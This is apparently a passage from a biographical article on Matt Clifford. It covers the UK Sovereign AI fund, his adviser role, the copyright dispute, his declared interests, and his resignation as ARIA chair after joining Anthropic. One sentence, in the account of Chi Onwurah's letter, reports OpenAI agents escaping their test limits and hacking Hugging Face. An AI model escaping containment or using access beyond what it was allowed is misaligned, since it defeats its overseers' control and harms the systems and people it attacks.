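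The unit launched its main programme on 16 April 2026 with up to £500 million and James Wise, of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, as chair. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* offered start-ups up to a million hours on public AI chips, and companies that received investment would also get visa decisions within a working day. The unit's first equity investment was in Callosum, an EF-backed London company whose software makes different kinds of chips work together. Six other companies received time on public supercomputers.

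Callosum raised $100 million that August, with the public fund among its backers (Dina, 2026, *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*). Clifford had left Downing Street more than eight months before the fund's first investment, and there is no sign that he helped choose the company. But he had recommended a fund for the kind of business EF creates, and the first company it backed came from EF.

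In May the fund backed Ineffable Intelligence, which works on new learning algorithms, and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs (Global Government Forum, *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*, 2026). In November it invested in Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems. In December Doubleword and Arondite won the first contracts under a separate £180 million Sovereign AI procurement scheme (Wraight, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, 2026). The companies keep their intellectual property.

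There is dispute over how British the fund's beneficiaries are. Tom Darling's organisation, The New Contract, found through freedom of information requests that Americans owned more than a third of the companies the fund had backed. In *Who owns the future?*, Darling (2026) added that the government had attached no conditions to stop companies moving abroad or being sold to a technology giant. His figure is a share of companies, so it doesn't show how much of the money went to American-owned ones. The fund did secure a right of first refusal on future investment in some of the companies that received computing time. That could give the public a stake in their success, but it wouldn't keep them in Britain.

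British officials see sovereign AI as "about leverage, not control", according to the US government's International Trade Administration, and don't claim that it means doing without American firms. That position is defensible for a medium-sized country, but it is more modest than the promise of national champions. EF also complicates that promise, because it moves the companies it backs to the San Francisco area while the fund tries to keep founders in Britain. When Clifford joined Anthropic in September 2026, openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) argued that British start-ups would be competing against the man meant to champion them.

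### Adviser to the prime minister

On the day the Plan came out, Starmer appointed Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser for a year. A minister, Feryal Clark, described the terms in a written answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). The post was unpaid, and Clifford reported directly to the prime minister and the science secretary. He was to bring together a team from Downing Street and DSIT to carry out the Plan and build Britain's AI capabilities. Much of the work was getting AI into public services. He kept his positions at EF and ARIA throughout.

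In June 2025 Clifford announced that he would leave at the end of July, just over halfway through the term. He said a family member was ill and that he needed "to rebalance a bit" after a very intense year (Nugent, 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*). He said he intended to spend his career "making AI go well for the UK and the world".

### The copyright dispute

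Developers train AI models on huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In recommendation 24, Clifford asked the government to make Britain's rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of such material, "at least as competitive" as the European Union's. EU law lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. Clifford argued that uncertainty over the law was holding back both AI and the creative industries, and that the European approach helped developers while leaving owners some control.

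Media and music businesses fought the government's proposals. In early 2025 Beeban Kidron, a filmmaker and independent member of the House of Lords, called the consultation "fixed" in favour of AI companies. Some of the suspicion concerned Clifford's business connections. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that the Startup Coalition, a lobby group with funding from Google, had supported an exemption for AI developers and met Labour ministers about AI and copyright roughly once a month. EF's chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board, and EF held stakes in at least eight companies involved with the group.

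None of this proves that Clifford wrote the recommendation to benefit EF, and he had not proposed a blanket exemption. But an opt-out rule puts the burden on owners, and many of EF's companies stood to gain from it.

The government had not made the reform by January 2026, and ministers included no change to the mining rules in their progress report. They cited the Creative Content Exchange instead, a pilot marketplace where 12 institutions, including The National Archives and the Natural History Museum, can license digital material. It resembles Clifford's recommendation 13, which proposed a copyright-cleared collection of British media that the country could license abroad. Ministers had only partly accepted that recommendation a year earlier.

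### His investments and the public register

DSIT first published Clifford's outside interests on 10 October 2024, five weeks after his formal appointment as lead reviewer had ended. The same day, it answered a freedom of information request about shareholders in Faculty, a British AI company in which Clifford had invested. Asked how many conflicts officials had found, the department said in its *Response* (2024) that it held no total. It said its permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant, had agreed "comprehensive and robust mitigations".

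The published list included more than 40 direct shareholdings, among them one in the defence company Helsing, but it was incomplete. In January 2025 Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Clifford had joined the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI, a month before he began work on the Plan. Starmer's business adviser, Varun Chandra, had created the fund. DSIT told the reporters that Clifford had left, but he was still on the fund's website, and Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down only that week. Clifford said the role was unpaid, and that he had attended no board meetings and advised none of the fund's AI companies.

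EF's own holdings were a much larger gap. In March 2025 Democracy for Sale obtained a fuller list, showing EF's stakes in 449 technology companies. Clifford co-owned EF, so he had an indirect interest in all of them. Many were young companies of uncertain value. Without their names, the public couldn't check whether a policy helped a particular company, though anyone could have guessed that an investment firm owned shares in start-ups.

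DSIT had not responded to questions about the fuller list when the story came out. In January, responding to the Hakluyt story, it had said that Clifford had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full". Democracy for Sale also understood then that he had told officials about Hakluyt and EF's investments, and that they had withheld the investments as commercially sensitive. If so, the main failure was the department's. The code for public appointees requires them to declare relevant interests publicly, so telling officials in private isn't enough. Even the February 2025 version called Clifford EF's chief executive, 14 months after he had given up the job.

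The conditions for his adviser post are in DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. They covered companies working mainly on AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure. The most important were these:

- Clifford could make no new investments in such companies, and he needed written permission to change the size of his existing holdings.
- He had to stay out of any discussion or decision in which he had a financial interest, and out of all public procurement decisions.
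- He could take no part in EF's investment decisions, or advise EF or its AI companies, during the appointment and for ten weeks afterwards.
- EF could not invest in AI companies he had advised or coached since his appointment.
- He had to try to sell his Faculty shares as soon as reasonably possible, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement.

He had sold the Faculty shares by 24 February 2025. The price limit meant he couldn't profit from any rise in their value while he was in government.

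These were serious restrictions, and they worked well for decisions about a single company, such as a contract or an investment, but much less well for general policy. Clifford kept nearly all his other holdings, and if he had recused himself from every decision that might make British AI companies more valuable, he would have had almost nothing to do as the prime minister's AI adviser. DSIT also wrote that it did not expect his position at ARIA to conflict with the adviser post. In August 2026, when he was about to join Anthropic, officials again relied on recusal to let him stay at ARIA, as McDonald told MPs.

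## Anthropic and the departure from ARIA, August 2025 to December 2026

Clifford left Downing Street in the summer of 2025 but remained chair of ARIA and EF. On 3 September 2025 he appeared before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee with Ilan Gur, ARIA's departing first chief executive. The session was friendly, at least at the start. In the UK Parliament transcript, the committee's chair calls both the talent ARIA had attracted and the range of its programmes "very impressive". On 4 September 2026 the committee's chair wrote to the government to complain that Clifford had a conflict of interest.

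### The speech on making the UK "rich again"

In October 2025 Clifford spoke at a Looking for Growth event at Indigo, a venue in London's O2 arena. The group campaigns for Britain to build more homes and infrastructure. Clifford says his speech has since had well over a million views. Labour and Conservative MPs also spoke, as did Dominic Cummings, who had pushed for the agency that became ARIA. The crowd was young and largely male, with many founders and technology workers, according to the local news site South East Londoner. Pearce (2025) wrongly called Clifford a co-founder of Looking for Growth in *A speech that makes you proud to be British*.

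Clifford told the audience that Britain had once been the richest country in the world. He listed many of its discoveries and inventions, from gravity and natural selection to the jet engine, the postal service and golf. Then he said the country had "broken our relationship with history, risk and success". He wanted people to get rich by making new things and everyone else to celebrate them for it.

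He also made a case for growth to people who care more about fairness or safety. In the longest extract, which City AM printed, he said that people look after each other more readily when they don't feel they are "scrapping over a shrinking pie", and that safer streets need money too. Martin (2025), in *Make Britain rich again*, called the speech "so damn cheering" and praised its mix of realism and optimism.

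Fixing Britain's *Make Britain Rich Again* gives Clifford's target as growth of 3% a year, enough to make Britain three times richer by 2065. The page is by an anonymous admirer and gets parts of his career wrong, but the arithmetic is right. Growth of 3% a year for 40 years multiplies an economy by about 3.3, while growth of 1% a year would increase it by only about half.

Press reports of the speech mention few policies. City AM noted that nobody at the event talked about taxes, interest rates or public spending, although the Budget was a month away. Clifford was more specific the following April, when Amol Rajan interviewed him for the BBC's *Going for Growth* (2026). He said that if Britain had kept growing as fast as it did before the 2008 financial crisis, output per person would be £15,000 higher. When Rajan pointed out that Germany, Italy and other countries had slowed down too, Clifford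 called that "a totally bizarre way to look at the problem". That reply doesn't address the possibility that some of the causes lie outside Britain and that the old growth rate could not have lasted.

Clifford thought Britain had succeeded at advanced science and industry, the hard part of a modern economy, but failed at the basics of housing, transport and energy. He blamed a "vetocracy", in which almost anyone can stop a project. A man whose garden a new house would overlook can complain on local television, but nobody interviews the 15-year-old who has to live in a box room because the house was never built. His favourite example was the Sizewell C nuclear power station, whose environmental report ran to 44,000 pages. He thought a government that really put growth first would have to accept upsetting people.

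He also wanted pension funds to invest more in companies. By his figures, British funds held about three quarters of their assets in shares in the late 1990s and hold about a quarter now. He had raised nearly $1 billion for venture funds over 15 years, none of it from British pension funds, while American state pension funds were his biggest investors. As a venture capitalist, he stood to benefit if pension funds invested more in venture capital, but the argument also helped him answer people who asked how a British patriot could send EF's founders to Silicon Valley for money. He said the country should make founders want to stay rather than try to stop them leaving.

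Some critics had called the speech trickle-down economics, or Liz Truss with better public relations. Clifford replied that many of the people who would lose most from his programme were already rich, such as planning lawyers and landlords who profit from the housing shortage.

### How AI fitted into his argument

Clifford told the BBC that AI might do more than anything else to restart growth, because it could let each worker produce more. He said the most important thing Britain could do was adopt it quickly, and compared AI to steam power, where building the railways mattered more than inventing the engine. The country depends on finance, professional services, life sciences and the creative industries, and he expected AI to change all of them. He said British firms could grow a great deal if they adopted it early, but would lose business to foreign competitors if they were slow.

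He was fairly relaxed about jobs. He expected serious disruption at individual firms but didn't believe that entry-level office work would disappear. He pointed out that chess is far bigger today than when a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He admitted that the comparison was narrow, and it is, because people watch chess for the human competition but hire accountants for other reasons.

He worried more about where the money would go. A government normally uses the taxes from new technology to help the people who lose out. If AI replaced British workers while the profits went to American companies, Britain would need to spend more just as its tax receipts fell. He therefore wanted some important AI companies in Britain, for the tax they would pay and for a say in how the world governs AI. He also wanted them to give Britain leverage, which he felt it had lacked when he negotiated with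 two American administrations.

Clifford told Rajan he had gone into government partly because he didn't want a handful of American firms to decide the future of AI by themselves. He had just given up his full-time role at EF and wanted to "do something big" that would help both Britain and the safe development of AI. Three months later, officials learned that he was going to work for Anthropic, an American AI company.

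### The job at Anthropic

Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs at the start of September 2026. He works full-time from London and leads the company's relations with governments outside North America. On Mastodon, Penfrat (2026) wrote "Ah the beautiful revolving door" before quoting a press report of the appointment.

Clifford reports to Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had appointed as its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August. Dastin reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that Cuéllar would work from San Francisco, report to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and also handle relations with the US government. According to Anthropic, Cuéllar had worked in the White House and federal agencies under three presidents and co-led a California working group on frontier AI.

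Clifford explained his decision in a post that The Stack quoted. He wrote that the decisions shaping AI's impact "shouldn't be made by any one actor", that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how their societies used the technology, and that Anthropic took this seriously. The company told The Stack that he would be part of a 70-person policy and global affairs team. On his website, Clifford describes the job as working with governments to manage the transition to powerful AI.

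His reason for joining fits what he had told the BBC in April. But he had wanted Britain to have more bargaining power with American AI companies, and he now represents one of them to Britain. He may well be able to make Anthropic listen to governments, but his job is to represent Anthropic when it and a government want different things.

### The conflict at ARIA

Clifford at first intended to remain chair of ARIA. The science minister, Chris McDonald, later told MPs that officials at the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which by then was responsible for the agency, learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July. They assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and decided that they could manage it.

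In August they agreed mitigations with the department's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards to stop the company gaining from anything he learned at ARIA. His first term as chair also ended that month, so August would have been a natural time for him to leave.

The appointment became public on 2 September. Anthropic said the same day that Clifford would recuse himself from any matters involving the company, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*.

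Two days later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. The first half of her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), was about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. The question was awkward for Clifford too, because he had helped negotiate the voluntary testing agreement at Bletchley Park.

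She then described Clifford's new job as "a global lobbying role" and said that keeping the chair of ARIA, a public body that funded so much AI-related research, created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect ARIA's independence, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to resolve.

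ARIA also holds a licence to use Anthropic's technology, as it does with other AI providers, so its chair had gone to work for one of its suppliers. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* credits the news site Sifted with reporting the licence. Anthropic told Sifted that ARIA's executives had handled the commercial discussions with outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall", and that Clifford had neither taken part in nor seen them.

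### The resignation

On 6 September, four days after the Anthropic job became public, Clifford decided to step down, and he announced it the next day. He wrote that he didn't want the new role to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". He agreed to stay until 6 November because Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, had asked for time to find a replacement, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026). Onwurah said the decision was right but that "important questions remain".

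Accounts differ on whether Clifford was forced to resign. The Guardian reported that disquiet among senior MPs had forced him to stand down, and the news aggregator AInauten carried part of the story. Clifford presented the resignation as his own choice, and McDonald told MPs that Clifford had decided to go.

Both accounts could be true. He had planned to keep the post but changed his mind two days after Onwurah's letter, so the criticism very likely influenced him. But Reynolds asked him to stay for two more months, which ministers do not usually ask of someone they have just forced out. Most likely, political pressure made the position too uncomfortable for him to keep, and no minister had to dismiss him.

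### The safeguards and the handover

McDonald answered Onwurah on 18 September, the deadline she had set. He listed a further set of conditions for Clifford's last weeks at ARIA:

- Clifford had to stay out of discussions and decisions that could influence the AI industry in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic, even indirectly.
- He could not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and he had to keep sensitive government information confidential. ARIA also had to take care over what it shared about Anthropic and the AI industry.
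- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while he remained, and he had to stay out of all papers, discussions and decisions about possible ones.
- He could not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile, or appear to do so.
- He had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions might seem to conflict with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concerns early.

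ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these conditions, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board on them.

The ban on partnerships was the strongest of the five rules, because it didn't depend on Clifford judging his own conflicts and anyone at ARIA could see whether the agency had followed it. The rule on information was much harder to enforce, because a fortnightly report of the meetings he left couldn't show what he remembered from the ones he attended.

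McDonald said he was confident in these arrangements but had asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest. In his letter, he summarised the August assessment in a few sentences but did not answer Onwurah's most useful question, which was when a conflict would be too serious to be managed by recusal. He left her questions about AI safety to Narayan.

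By the beginning of November, Clifford's website described his time as ARIA's chair in the past tense. The government does not appear to have named his successor by early December.

### Whether recusal could have worked

Clifford's defenders have a reasonable case on grants and contracts. ARIA's programme directors choose most of what it funds, its executives dealt with Anthropic, and the department examined the arrangement before he started his new job. The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

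The case is weaker on information, because a chair can learn what a British company or research group is working on without approving its grant. Clifford had told the BBC that ARIA was funding new chips and more energy-efficient ways to run AI, and any large AI company would like early news of such work. His resignation ended his access to new information, but he still knew whatever he had learned in four years as chair.

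Recusal also works best when conflicts are rare. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a strict rule would have kept its chair out of much of the agency's business, while a loose one would have left the conflict in place. DSIT had faced a similar problem over Clifford's investments when he advised Starmer. As ARIA's chair, he was also responsible for making sure the agency had a robust policy on conflicts of interest, which would have been hard to oversee when the most obvious conflict was his own.

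In January 2026 ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed Clifford as the prime minister's adviser, more than five months after he was due to leave that post. Board members had to declare their personal shareholdings to ARIA, but the agency did not publish them.

Complaints about a revolving door went beyond ARIA. Rishi Sunak has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, the former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI, and the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg worked for Meta until 2025. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy into a company soon after leaving government can make it harder for the state to argue for caution later. Beeban Kidron, who had fought the government over copyright, welcomed Clifford's resignation and called for a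 clear separation between the interests of technology companies and those of citizens.

Formal rules probably did not restrict Clifford's move from Downing Street to Anthropic. Britain's business appointment rules can delay or limit the jobs that former ministers, civil servants and special advisers take, usually for up to two years. Clifford joined Anthropic within that period, 13 months after he was due to leave Downing Street. But although he had reported directly to the prime minister on AI, he had been an unpaid outside adviser, a role that doesn't fit easily into any of those groups. Neither Onwurah's letter nor McDonald's reply mentioned the rules. The ten-week limit on his work for EF after he left Downing Street had expired in October 2025.
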